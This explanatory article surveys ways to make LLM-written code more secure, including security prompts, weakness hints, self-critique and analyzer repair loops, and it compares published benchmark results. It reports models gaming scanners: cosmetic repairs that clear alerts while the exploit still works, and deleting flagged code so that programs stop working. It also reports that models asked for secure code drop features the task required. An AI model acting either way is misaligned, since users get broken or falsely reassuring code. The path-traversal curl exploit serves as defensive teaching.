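# Security prompts and self-repair loops for code written by language models

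## How generated code is made safer without retraining, and how the result is measured

Large language models, which power coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. These programs often do what the user asked but contain flaws that an attacker could exploit. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic attempt to measure how often this happens. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with a gap that a programmer could easily fill in an insecure way, and had Copilot complete them. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

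To make generated code safer, researchers have trained models further on examples of safe and unsafe code, and have changed how a model picks each next piece of text. Both approaches require access to the inside of the model, which a developer who rents one over the internet does not have. Other methods require only sending the model text and reading its reply. A developer can ask for secure code, name the weakness to avoid, have the model criticize its own work, or run a security scanner and give the model the findings.

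### A route that deletes an image

Flask is a small Python framework for web applications, and a route is the function that Flask runs when a request arrives at a particular address. Suppose a developer asks a model for a route that deletes an uploaded image, with the file name coming from the request. A plausible answer looks like this:

```python
import os
from flask import Flask, request

app = Flask(__name__)
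IMAGE_DIR = "/srv/app/images"

@app.route("/delete", methods=["POST"])
def delete_image():
    name = request.form["name"]
    os.remove(os.path.join(IMAGE_DIR, name))
    return "Deleted"
```

The route works: a request naming `cat.png` deletes `cat.png`. But nothing confines the name to the image folder, and in a path two dots mean "the folder above". The whole attack fits on one line:

```
curl -d "name=../app.db" localhost:5000/delete
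```

The path becomes `/srv/app/images/../app.db`, which refers to the same file as `/srv/app/app.db`, so the application deletes its own database. An absolute path has the same effect, because `os.path.join` discards the folder when the name begins with a slash.

Models do write code like this. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) asked seven models for a route that returns an image by name. Gemini's version would have sent any file on the server. The version from IBM's watsonx used a Flask function that serves files only from a given folder. Pearce and colleagues had earlier tested Copilot on a similar image route. Of its 23 completions, 5 were vulnerable, including the one Copilot ranked highest.

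Some obvious repairs for path traversal fail. Normalizing the path, which means resolving its `..` segments, is not enough by itself. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), a study of this flaw in GitHub projects, describes file servers that join the folder and the file name, normalize the result, and still end up at the system's password file. Cutting `../` out of the name also fails. If an attacker sends `....//app.db`, the filter removes the `../` in the middle and leaves `../app.db`. A list of forbidden spellings is never complete because, as *A Simple and Intuitive Algorithm for Preventing Directory Traversal Attacks* (2019) observes, the path of one file can be written in infinitely many ways.

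A correct fix works out the final location and then checks it:

```python
from pathlib import Path
from flask import abort

IMAGE_DIR = Path("/srv/app/images").resolve()

@app.route("/delete", methods=["POST"])
def delete_image():
    target = (IMAGE_DIR / request.form["name"]).resolve()
    if not target.is_relative_to(IMAGE_DIR) or not target.is_file():
        abort(404)
    os.remove(target)
    return "Deleted"
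```

Here `resolve()` removes the dots and follows any links, and `is_relative_to` compares the two paths folder by folder. Comparing only the opening characters would let `/srv/app/images_old` pass as being inside `/srv/app/images`. Neither version of the route checks who sent the request, so any visitor can still delete any image even after the fix. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives a similar fix for a real flaw in Gradio, a library for building web interfaces.

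Security researchers label such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Path traversal, the flaw in the image route, is CWE-22. The missing login check is CWE-306, and SQL injection, where an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, is CWE-89. The entries form a tree that runs from general types to specific ones, and a piece of code can match several at once. Pearce and colleagues show a few lines of C that match five. A match does not prove that anyone can exploit the code, and their count did not consider whether anyone could.

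### The four interventions

All four methods start from the same request for an image-deletion route. A generic security prompt adds an instruction such as "write secure code", worded the same for every task. A weakness-specific hint tells the model that code for this task is prone to CWE-22, and may add that the path has to stay inside the image folder. In self-critique, the model checks its own route for flaws and rewrites it without any outside tool. A repair loop runs an analyzer on the route, gives the model the finding about the `os.remove` line to fix, and repeats until the analyzer finds nothing or the loop reaches a limit.

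The methods depend on different knowledge. The hint helps only if someone knows in advance which weakness the code is likely to have. The loop can act only on what the analyzer detects, while the generic prompt and self-critique rely on what the model already knows about security.

### What an analyzer reports

A static analyzer looks for insecure patterns in code without running it. It reports each finding as an alert with a rule, a line of code, a message and usually a CWE number.

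The simpler analyzers match patterns. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree and runs checks over it, while Semgrep applies rules that follow the syntax of the code they look for. A pattern rule for the image route might flag every call to `os.remove` whose argument is not a fixed string.

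Data-flow analysis follows values through the program. CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, stores the code as a database and can trace a value from one function to the next. The analysis needs a list of sources, where outside data enters (here `request.form`), and a list of sinks, where that data can do harm (here `os.remove`). The analyzer raises an alert when a value can travel from a source to a sink without passing through a known safeguard. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, found that data-flow analysis was the most common technique. It also found that only 11.8% of the analyzers were claimed to have detected at least one exploitable vulnerability.

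A false alarm is an alert on code that nobody can exploit. The pattern rule above would flag the image route even after the correct fix, and so would a data-flow analyzer whose list of safeguards lacked `is_relative_to`. A miss is a real weakness that raises no alert. *SPLASH* (2026) gives a common reason for misses: analyzers are good at flagging dangerous code that is present, but a missing check often leaves no pattern to match. The missing login check on the image route is an example.

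In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) measured both errors on a small scale. They inspected a sample of generated Python programs by hand and compared their verdicts with those of three analyzers and two language models.

| | Insecure programs caught (of 21) | Secure programs wrongly flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
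| Qwen2.5-72B (language model) | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B (language model) | 21 | 21 |

Researchers usually express such results as precision, the share of flagged programs that are insecure, and recall, the share of insecure programs that are flagged. CodeQL had perfect precision here but a recall of about 10%. Llama's recall was perfect only because it flagged every program, so its verdicts were useless for telling secure code from insecure code. The sample is tiny and both language models date from 2024, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between the tools.

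### Deciding whether a program is secure

Anyone who tests an intervention has to decide whether each resulting program is secure. The method they use to decide is their security oracle, and much of the disagreement over these interventions comes from the choice of oracle.

Grading with an analyzer takes the least effort and can cover thousands of programs, but it is subject to all the errors described above. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), which grades with CodeQL, therefore calls the resulting score a proxy rather than an absolute guarantee. A worse problem arises when the same analyzer also drives the repair loop, because the model then revises its code to clear the same alerts that determine its grade.

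Other oracles run the code. A security test for the image route would send `../app.db` and check that the database is intact. A live attack sends exploits to the whole running application. BaxBench, a benchmark of web back ends, measures security this way. A successful exploit shows that the application is vulnerable. If every exploit fails, the application may still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody thought to write, or it may never have started, in which case no exploit could succeed.

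The remaining method is to have a model or human experts read the code and judge whether it is secure. Experts can disagree. Lunghi and colleagues had two engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, label the same 50 programs, and the two agreed on only 33 (66%). One called 30 of the programs secure and the other 17. The model that served as judge in the same study agreed more often with each engineer, on 74% of the programs with one and 72% with the other. This is much better than Llama's result in the table above. A model judge needs to be checked against human labels before its verdicts are relied on, and even then they can be no more certain than those labels.

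### The combined rate

A function that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so any scanner would pass it. Dai and colleagues show a case where a model first wrote a working program with a path traversal flaw. With a security technique switched on, the model returned only the import lines and the name of the function.

The remedy is to grade each program for both security and functionality. The combined rate is the share of tasks for which the program works and is also judged secure. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced a version of this rate, along with a benchmark that pairs functional tests with security checks. Many earlier studies had measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another.

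The share of programs that are both working and secure cannot be calculated from separate scores for each. If 80% of programs work and 60% are secure, the share that are both could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how many programs fail both tests.

Under this measure, a secure program that fails one functional test out of ten gets no credit. Dai and colleagues therefore also propose a score that gives partial credit. An insecure program scores 0. A secure one scores (e^p − 1)/(e − 1), where p is the share of functional tests it passes and e is about 2.718. A secure program that passes every test scores 1, and one that passes half of them scores about 0.38.

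An invented example shows why the combined rate matters. A model writes 100 programs, and a repair loop then works on those with alerts.

| Invented numbers, 100 programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with an alert | 40 | 10 |
| Works and is secure | 45 | 38 |
| Works but is insecure | 35 | 22 |
| Does not work | 20 | 40 |

Of the 40 flagged programs, 33 were insecure and 7 were false alarms. The loop cleared 30 of them. In 20 of these, the model removed the flagged operation and the program stopped working. Of those 20, 13 had been insecure and 7 had been fine. In the other 10, the model made a cosmetic repair, a change that makes the alert disappear while the attack still succeeds. No insecure program became a secure, working one, and the combined rate fell from 45% to 38%. A paper could still truthfully report that alerts fell by 75%, or that the number of working but insecure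 programs fell by 37%.

The 75% figure is a relative reduction, meaning that 30 of the 40 programs originally flagged no longer have an alert. The share of all programs with an alert fell by 30 percentage points, from 40% to 10%. The two measures differ more when the starting rate is low. A fall from 4% to 1% is also a 75% reduction, but it affects only 3 programs in every 100.

Real experiments have also reduced scanner alerts while lowering the combined rate. Lunghi and colleagues passed Semgrep alerts to the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash while it was writing the BaxBench applications. The share of programs with a Semgrep alert fell from 34.1% to 3.6%, but the combined rate also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%. The most frequent alert concerned a network setting that the task required, and without that setting nothing could reach the application. On a benchmark without this conflict, the same method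 raised the combined rate. Dai and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 and PromSec, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt until Bandit raises no alert. On one benchmark, the share of programs that passed Bandit rose from 75% to 85%, while the combined rate fell from 32% to 24%.

### Where models stand when nobody mentions security

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, regularly tests the code that models write when the prompt contains no security instruction. In July, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gave an average pass rate of 56%. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

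Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 tasks in four programming languages. For each task, the model completed a function that it could write either securely or insecurely, and Veracode's own analyzer graded the code. The test covers four kinds of flaw: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (where an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser) and log injection (where an attacker's text creates false log entries). The update doesn't report how often code was both secure and functionally correct, because besides security, the test measured only whether the syntax was valid.

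It is hard to tell how much of the six-point rise is progress. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from stronger models added in October. The results for each flaw barely changed. Cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%, while SQL injection stayed near 83%, cryptography near 87% and log injection near 12%. With equal weighting, the four rates average about 49% in July and 50% in October, both well below the headline figures. Vonk found no published weighting that would explain the difference.

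The top score of 73% is also only a small improvement. Veracode gives the previous high as 68%, but its spring update had already reported 70% to 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models. The two leading models still wrote a flaw that the scanner recognized in more than a quarter of the tasks.

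## The case for simply asking for secure code

A developer can add "write secure code" to a request to any model, without a scanner or any knowledge of security. People who favour this kind of generic prompt also think that models already know how to avoid most common flaws. On this view, a model writes insecure code mainly because nobody mentioned security, and a reminder is enough to make it use what it knows.

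There is good evidence that models can write more secure code than they do by default. *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Firouzi and Ghafari, who gave GPT-3.5 100 encryption questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Only 3 of the answers were free of security violations. When the request asked the same model for a "secure" solution, the number rose to 42.

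Models seldom volunteer this knowledge. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) tested three models on programming questions that contained insecure code and found that they rarely warned the user unless asked. Few of the questions involved path traversal, the flaw in the image route, and the models noticed it once at most. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites work that measured a gap between the secure-coding principles models know and the code they write.

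### What people write and where they put it

The shortest generic prompts add a single word. Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, changed "Generate Python code for the following" to "Generate secure Python code for the following". Bruni and colleagues tried adding a sentence at the end, such as "make sure the code follows best practices for secure code", or a threat: "Any insecure coding patterns will result in a fine." They also tried giving the model a persona, in one version telling it that it was "a developer who is very security-aware and avoids weaknesses in the code".

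Other prompts are a paragraph long. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested one that begins "Apply OWASP Top 10 best practices throughout", referring to a well-known list of the main security risks in web applications. It then lists nine specific requirements, covering database queries, password hashing, input validation, forged requests, access control, session cookies, security headers, error messages and the storage of secrets. The prompt is still generic, because it is the same for every application. On the image route, the access control requirement might lead a model to add the missing login check. But the prompt doesn't mention file paths, so the model would have to work out that "Validate and sanitise all user input" applies to the file name.

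A developer can type such text into each request, but storing it usually makes more sense. It can go in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, or in a project rules file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which a coding agent reads when it starts work. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a guide to writing security instructions for code assistants.

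Some agents also accept installable packages of instructions, known as skills. In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a report for the security consultancy IOActive, Flood (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex app on 730 tasks with and without a security skill. Automated detectors rated 640 programs secure with the skill and 605 without it.

### The early comparisons

Tony and colleagues made the first broad comparison of prompts for secure code. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 150 programming tasks, each prone to one of 18 common weaknesses, using seven prompts. They read every program, discarded those that did not do what the task described, and ran Bandit on the rest. To test Bandit's reliability, they inspected 315 programs by hand, and their findings agreed strongly with its results.

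The table gives the average number of weaknesses that Bandit found per program, for six of the seven prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.756 |
| The word "secure" added | 0.487 | 0.476 | 0.662 |
| Prevent the top CWE weaknesses | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.455 |
| Act as a security expert | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.666 |
| Remedies for the weakness the task invites | 0.379 | 0.582 | 0.600 |
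| Self-critique | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.265 |

Adding the word "secure" reduced weaknesses by 12% to 19%, depending on the model. The weakness-specific prompt was the best of the six for GPT-3 but had almost no effect on GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, a generic request to prevent the top CWE weaknesses led to a lower weakness rate than the remedies written for each task. Self-critique worked best for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

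The evidence that adding the word "secure" helps is weaker than the table suggests. Tony and colleagues mainly tested weaknesses per line of code, and after they corrected for multiple comparisons, the effect was not significant for any of the three models. Measuring weaknesses per line also makes the improvement look larger, because programs get longer when the prompt mentions security. GPT-4's programs grew from an average of 17 lines to 22. Its weaknesses fell by 43% per line but only 12% per program.

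Bruni and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with newer models. They generated ten programs for each combination of prompt and task, across 202 Python tasks, and left the models' normal randomness on. Tony and colleagues had turned it off and generated only one. Bruni and colleagues checked the code with Semgrep and CodeQL and found that the security-aware persona reduced vulnerabilities in code from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by up to 56%.

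This conflicts with the earlier study, in which a persona was the least effective of the security prompts. The two studies used different persona wording, models, scanners and sampling, so it is hard to say what caused the reversal. Wording can matter even when it has nothing to do with security. *The Language of Security* (2026) varied the syntax of 150 prompts in many ways and scanned the resulting code. For the model Phi4, 38% of Python programs were vulnerable with the original prompts and 45% with the reworded ones. A difference of a few points between two security prompts may therefore be weak evidence that one is better.

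The models in the two comparisons are now old, but newer ones still write code that triggers alerts on the same tasks. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave 26 of the 150 tasks to four more recent Claude models. The best of them, Opus 4.8, produced a first draft without any alerts only 54% of the time.

Better wording can still help newer models. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code* describes SecureForge, a Stanford system that improves system prompts automatically. When researchers asked GPT-5.4 for secure code and listed the security issues to avoid, 15.8% of the programs that passed their unit tests had security flaws. With SecureForge's system prompt, the figure was 10.1%.

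### Four hundred web applications

Andročec tested a generic one-paragraph security prompt on complete programs, using 100 specifications for web applications. These ranged from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with user roles and workflows. Two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex CLI (running GPT-5.5), built each application twice, once from the plain specification and once from the same specification with the prompt added at the end.

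Andročec then ran all 400 applications through the same set of scanners. Some analyzed the source code, some looked up the applications' packages in databases of known vulnerabilities, and others sent requests to the running applications. After Andročec set aside likely false alarms, 6,721 findings remained.

With both agents, the average fell from about 20 findings per application to between 13 and 14. After adjusting for agent, programming language and application complexity, Andročec estimated that applications built with the paragraph had about 35% fewer findings (rate ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71).

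| | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| High-severity findings in the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity findings in its dependencies | 198 | 344 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Codex CLI | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Median time to build, Claude Code | 180 seconds | 350 seconds |
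| Median time to build, Codex CLI | 129 seconds | 168 seconds |

Most of the reduction came from problems a scanner can detect by reading an application's responses, such as missing security headers (instructions that make a visitor's browser apply extra protections), unsafe cookie settings and default settings that reveal too much. These are worth fixing, but many concern a second line of defence. The paragraph given to the agents also names headers, cookies and error messages explicitly, so part of the result is that the agents did what they were told. The fall in high-severity findings in the application's own code, from 103 to 54, is stronger evidence that the code became safer. All of these are scanner findings, though, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them.

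#### Why the applications gained dependencies

The security paragraph roughly doubled the number of dependencies (packages of other people's code) that each application declared, because the agents treated its requirements as features to build. Twenty of the specifications for Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript on servers, described applications with no users or accounts. Andročec could compare 38 pairs of applications built from these specifications. Of the 38 applications built with the paragraph, 36 declared a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 of those built without it.

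More packages meant more advisories, which are public notices of known vulnerabilities in a package. To find out whether the agents had also chosen riskier packages, Andročec compared 86 pairs of Node.js applications in which both versions declared their dependencies. High-severity advisories rose from 2.19 to 3.93 per application, a factor of 1.79, and direct dependencies rose from 4.49 to 9.87, a factor of 2.20. Dividing advisories by dependencies gives 0.487 per dependency without the paragraph and 0.398 with it. When Andročec calculated the ratio for each application and averaged the results, it hardly changed, rising from 0.366 to 0.371.

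The adjustment shows that the packages were no riskier on average, but the extra advisories still apply because whoever runs the application installs all the packages. These advisories may matter less than a flaw in code that handles visitors' requests, since they concern tools that compile a package during installation.

Three packages accounted for all 220 high-severity advisories that came from newly added dependencies. One was `bcrypt`, which hashes passwords, and the other two handle databases and session storage. Equivalent packages exist that do not need the same tools. Among the applications that declared packages of this kind, the 12 that used only the alternatives had no high-severity advisories, while the other 67 averaged 5.1 each. Andročec noticed this pattern after looking at the data, and 12 applications is a small sample. Still, the pattern suggests an easy improvement to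 the prompt, naming the packages as well as the protections.

#### What the experiment cannot separate

The security paragraph made the prompt longer, mentioned security, and led the agents to build more. Any of these could have affected the number of findings. A longer prompt might make an agent work more carefully whatever the extra text is about, and an application with a login system differs from one without it in many ways besides security. Andročec proposes two further versions of the experiment. One would add a paragraph of the same length unrelated to security, and the other would require the same protections but forbid new direct dependencies.

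Writing the security paragraph takes little effort, but in the experiment Claude Code took almost twice as long to build the median application when given it, and someone has to keep the additional packages up to date.

### Experiments in which flaws did not fall

In *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods* (2026), Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues found no significant benefit from asking for secure code. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, each solve 200 tasks in C, C++, Java and Python. The generic prompt was "Write a secure code for the following prompt description". They graded the programs with SonarQube, a static analyzer.

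| Vulnerabilities found, all five models | No mention of security | "Write a secure code" |
|---|---|---|
| C | 74 | 73 |
| C++ | 48 | 48 |
| Java | 59 | 92 |
| Python | 21 | 28 |

The lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that the prompts had no effect. Kharma and colleagues tested each model and language separately, and in every case SonarQube flagged fewer than 10% of the 200 programs. A test on 200 tasks would not detect a drop from 9 flagged programs to 6. They acknowledge that they may have had too little data to find a real effect.

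Adding up their counts largely avoids this problem. Across all the models and languages, SonarQube flagged 161 of 4,000 programs without the security instruction and 175 of 4,000 with it. A one-third reduction like Andročec's would have brought the 161 down to about 107, which should have been detectable in a sample of this size. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the security instruction did not help these models much, at least with the kinds of flaw SonarQube detects.

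The increase in Java came largely from weak or risky encryption, where findings rose from 23 to 40, and hard-coded credentials, where they rose from 14 to 23. This may be because models asked for secure code add encryption or a login that the plain version did not have, and make mistakes in it. That would resemble what happened with Andročec's dependencies, although Kharma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

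Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, also found little change in the overall number of flawed programs. They gave GPT-4o 424 Python tasks, many of which involve risky operations such as running system commands. With a detailed prompt that did not mention security, 76.3% of the programs had at least one alert from Bandit or CodeQL. When the prompt asked for secure coding and warned of hostile users, the figure was 72.0%. Bandit's findings did become less severe, with high-severity alerts falling from 20.8% of the total to 13.6% and low-severity ones rising from 32.0% to 43.5%.

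Urmi and colleagues conclude that the prompts mainly redistributed risk. But part of this pattern may come from how Bandit works. They observed models replacing `os.system`, a dangerous way to run a system command, with the safer `subprocess`. Bandit raises a low-severity alert whenever a program imports `subprocess`, even if the program uses it safely. A program could therefore become safer and still be counted as flawed, only at a lower severity.

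The safer code did not always follow the request. In a sample of 15 tasks, GPT-4o removed or replaced something the task explicitly required in 3 cases with the plain prompt and in 9 or 10 with the security prompts.

A generic security prompt can also be given to any model, but it doesn't work equally well with all of them. Flood tested six levels of security prompting, from none to a request for self-review. Anthropic's models improved by 5.4 to 6.8 percentage points and OpenAI's by 0.2 to 1.2, while four of the five models that ran on local machines got worse. Some of Flood's figures contradict each other (the share of vulnerable Python programs is 43.4% in one place and 33.7% in another), so the exact sizes of these changes are not very reliable.

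### Defaults and program logic

Andročec suggests a way to reconcile these results. When an agent builds an application from scratch, it has to choose many default settings, and a security instruction can influence those choices. A single function involves few such choices, and in an existing project someone has already made them. If this is right, a generic prompt should help with headers, cookies and error messages, but much less when security depends on the program's logic.

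The types of finding that fell in the 400 applications fit this explanation. An agent can add a missing header without understanding what the application does, but to fix the image route, it has to notice that a name from the request ends up in a file operation. The paragraph also reduced findings by about 40% in the two simpler groups of applications and by 26% to 30% in the two more complex ones, although the difference was not clear enough to establish a trend. In SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing projects, hints about vulnerabilities did not solve the problem either.

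Kharma and colleagues' results fit less well. Choosing an encryption method and writing a password into the code are both defaults, yet these findings did not fall. In Tony and colleagues' study, adding "secure" to the prompt for GPT-3 changed the number of hard-coded passwords from 10 to 13, but Firouzi and Ghafari saw a large improvement in encryption from the same word. Knowing that something is a default does not seem to be enough to predict whether a generic prompt will fix it.

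A narrower explanation fits more of the evidence. A generic prompt may help most when a well-known safe alternative can replace the dangerous code without changing the task. For example, programs often use Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, for jobs that a safer function can do. In Tony and colleagues' results for GPT-3, findings of the type that covers `eval` (CWE-94) fell from 12 to 4 when the prompt included the word "secure". In Urmi and colleagues' study, the same type fell from 10.1% of GPT-4o's findings to 4.1%. Command injection did not improve in either study, perhaps because many tasks require running a command. The numbers are small, and Bandit's treatment of `subprocess` complicates the comparison.

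The amount of detail in the prompt may matter as well. Andročec's paragraph tells the agent not to hard-code secrets and names two acceptable password-hashing methods, while Kharma and colleagues' single sentence doesn't define "secure". The two studies also used models from different years, different scanners and programs of very different sizes, and any of these could explain the gap between their results. Testing the single sentence on Andročec's 100 specifications would show how much of the benefit comes from the detail.

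Neither study measured the share of programs that were both working and secure. Andročec checked that the applications started, which 386 of the 400 did, but not that every feature worked. This matters because the security techniques Kadam compared reduced scanner findings far more often than they increased that share. In *BaxBench* (2025), which tests both functionality and security, a generic security reminder helped reasoning models but not others.

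## The case for naming the weakness to avoid

People who favour weakness-specific hints think "write secure code" is too vague to act on, because it leaves the model to work out what could go wrong and what to do about it. A request that names the weakness and its remedy gives the model a definite instruction.

The mixed results for generic prompts give this view some support. Andročec's detailed paragraph reduced findings, but Kharma and colleagues' single sentence did not. A hint that names a specific weakness is narrower than either, because someone chooses it to fit the task.

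### Three hints for the image route

*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same example as the image route: "Get file name from request, validate the request, and delete the image file." A developer could add a hint about path traversal to this prompt in at least three ways.

| Kind of hint | Text added to the request |
|---|---|
| CWE number | Avoid CWE-22. |
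| Definition | Avoid CWE-22, path traversal: using outside input to build a file path without keeping the path inside the intended folder. |
| Task-specific remedy | Avoid CWE-22. The file name comes from the request, so `../` or an absolute path could lead outside the image folder. Resolve the full path first, then check that it is inside the image folder, and return a 404 error if it is not. |

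If the prompt gives only the number, the model has to recall what CWE-22 is, identify where it applies and choose a fix. The definition removes the first step. The task-specific remedy removes all three, and a model that follows it should produce something close to the correct fix. But a developer who writes that remedy has to know about absolute paths and that the check must come after resolving the path, and so has already done most of the security work.

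None of the three hints would remind the model about the missing login check.

### The largest reported reductions

*Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (Kharma, Alkhanafseh and colleagues, 2026) reports that hints with remedies reduced security findings by 94.5%. The method, Mitigation-Aware Chain-of-Thought (MA-CoT), first has a language model sort the task into one or more of seven categories, such as networking or parsing. It then looks up remedies for those categories in a database the researchers built. The final prompt combines these remedies with rules that apply to every task and a checklist for the programming language.

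Some of the remedies are very specific. The cryptography entry bans outdated algorithms by name, lists acceptable replacements, and specifies which encryption mode a Java program should request. The advice on file paths is vaguer. One general rule, "Normalize paths and prevent traversal", gives the goal but not a method that reliably achieves it.

The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in C, Java and Python. They used 200 tasks of their own and LLMSecEval, the set of 150 tasks in Tony and colleagues' comparison. In that comparison, a hint with remedies had helped GPT-3 but made little difference for GPT-3.5. The researchers compared MA-CoT with three baselines: the task alone, the task with "write secure code", and a chain-of-thought prompt that asked the model to reason in steps, one of which considered security. They used SonarQube to check the code for security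 problems, and two security researchers reviewed its findings to remove false alarms.

| SonarQube findings, all models and languages | LLMSecEval | The researchers' 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 73 | 92 |
| "Write secure code" | 54 | 100 |
| Chain-of-thought | 34 | 98 |
| MA-CoT | 4 | 39 |

MA-CoT did much better than every baseline on both sets. On LLMSecEval, findings in SonarQube's two most severe classes fell from 45 to 2, so the improvement extended to serious problems. The chain-of-thought prompt also asked the models to reason about security, but on the 200 tasks it did no better than a prompt containing only the task. This suggests that the remedies helped more than the extra reasoning.

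The 94.5% figure is a relative reduction from a low starting point. With one program for each task, language and model, each prompt produced 1,350 programs for LLMSecEval, so findings fell from about 5 per 100 programs to 0.3. Claude's Java programs accounted for 46 of the original 73 findings, and 24 of those 46 concerned uncaught exceptions. The other combinations of model and language still fell from 27 findings to 2, so Claude's Java programs alone do not explain the result. On the researchers' own tasks, the reduction was 57.6%.

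MA-CoT worked especially well where its remedies were most specific. On the 200 tasks, findings about weak or risky encryption fell from 35 to 7. With the remedies, Claude consistently encrypted messages using a modern mode that also detects tampering, instead of the outdated mode it often used without them.

In C, however, findings in the most severe class rose from 4 to 10. Most of the increase came from programs that tried to erase secrets from memory with `memset`. SonarQube flags this because a compiler may remove the call as unnecessary. Programs that didn't try to erase their secrets raised no such alert, so the count rose partly because some programs attempted extra protection in a flawed way.

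It is unclear how much of MA-CoT's benefit comes from choosing remedies for each task. MA-CoT also includes a long list of general rules, which is a detailed generic prompt in itself, and Kharma and colleagues tested only the complete combination. They also report no functional test results for these programs, so the share that is both secure and functionally correct is unknown.

An earlier experiment by Kharma and colleagues gives some reason to think that remedies matter. They added lists of relevant CWE entries to the prompt and found no statistically significant reduction in vulnerabilities, which they now attribute partly to listing weaknesses without saying how to fix them. But the experiment used older models, and its small counts made a real effect hard to detect.

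*Securing LLM Code Generation* (Aldosari and Aldawsari, 2026) also reports a large improvement, up to 77% according to Surikov, from "CWE-specific meta-prompting" on three open-source models and four programming languages. (Meta-prompting usually means using one prompt to produce or improve another.) It also reports that the choice of language affected the vulnerability rate about as much as the choice of model. The 77% is a best case, and Surikov's summary gives neither the baseline nor the security oracle, so it is hard to compare with the results for MA-CoT.

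### Someone has to know the weakness in advance

The main objection to these hints is that a developer who knows which weakness to expect needs the least help avoiding it. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) make this point about a weakness-specific prompt they tested, which assumes that the user knows which CWEs could appear in the code. They call this assumption "often unrealistic".

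They ran the test while developing SafeCoder, a method that trains models on secure and insecure programs, to see whether a prompt could do the same job. The generic prompt was an instruction to make sure the code contained no security vulnerabilities. The specific prompt included the number of the CWE that the task was designed to test and a one-sentence description, such as "The program uses a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm or protocol."

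| Model | Secure programs, task alone | Change with generic prompt (points) | Change with specific prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 54.7% | +2.1 | +2.7 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct-7B | 63.1% | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| OctoCoder | 60.5% | +3.6 | +3.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | 63.3% | +4.5 | +7.7 |

The generic prompt raised the rate by an average of 3.0 percentage points and the specific one by 5.3. He et al. conclude that neither kind of prompt significantly improves security. By comparison, SafeCoder raised the rate by about 30 points, to around 90%, across the models they trained.

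The test is weaker evidence against hints that include a remedy, because its specific prompt described the weakness without saying how to avoid it. All four models are also old now. The objection doesn't depend on these results, though, because a developer's request doesn't come with a known target weakness, as each task in such a test does.

MA-CoT partly answers the objection that the developer has to know the weakness, because a model classifies the task and the database supplies the remedies. Someone still has to write the database, and the classification has to lead to the right entry.

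### Hints that the model writes itself

Yan and colleagues had the model predict the weakness. Before writing any code, the model reads the task and lists five weaknesses the code might have, each with a CWE number and a short description. It then receives the task again with this list and writes code meant to avoid all five. For the image-deletion task, their example list includes path traversal, described as letting an attacker delete arbitrary files.

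The study tested eight models on three sets of Python tasks: SecCodePLT (1,071 tasks, mostly synthetic), SecurityEval (121 tasks covering a wide range of weaknesses) and CyberSecEval (321 tasks based on real open-source code). Each task has a target weakness, and CodeQL checked whether the generated program contained it.

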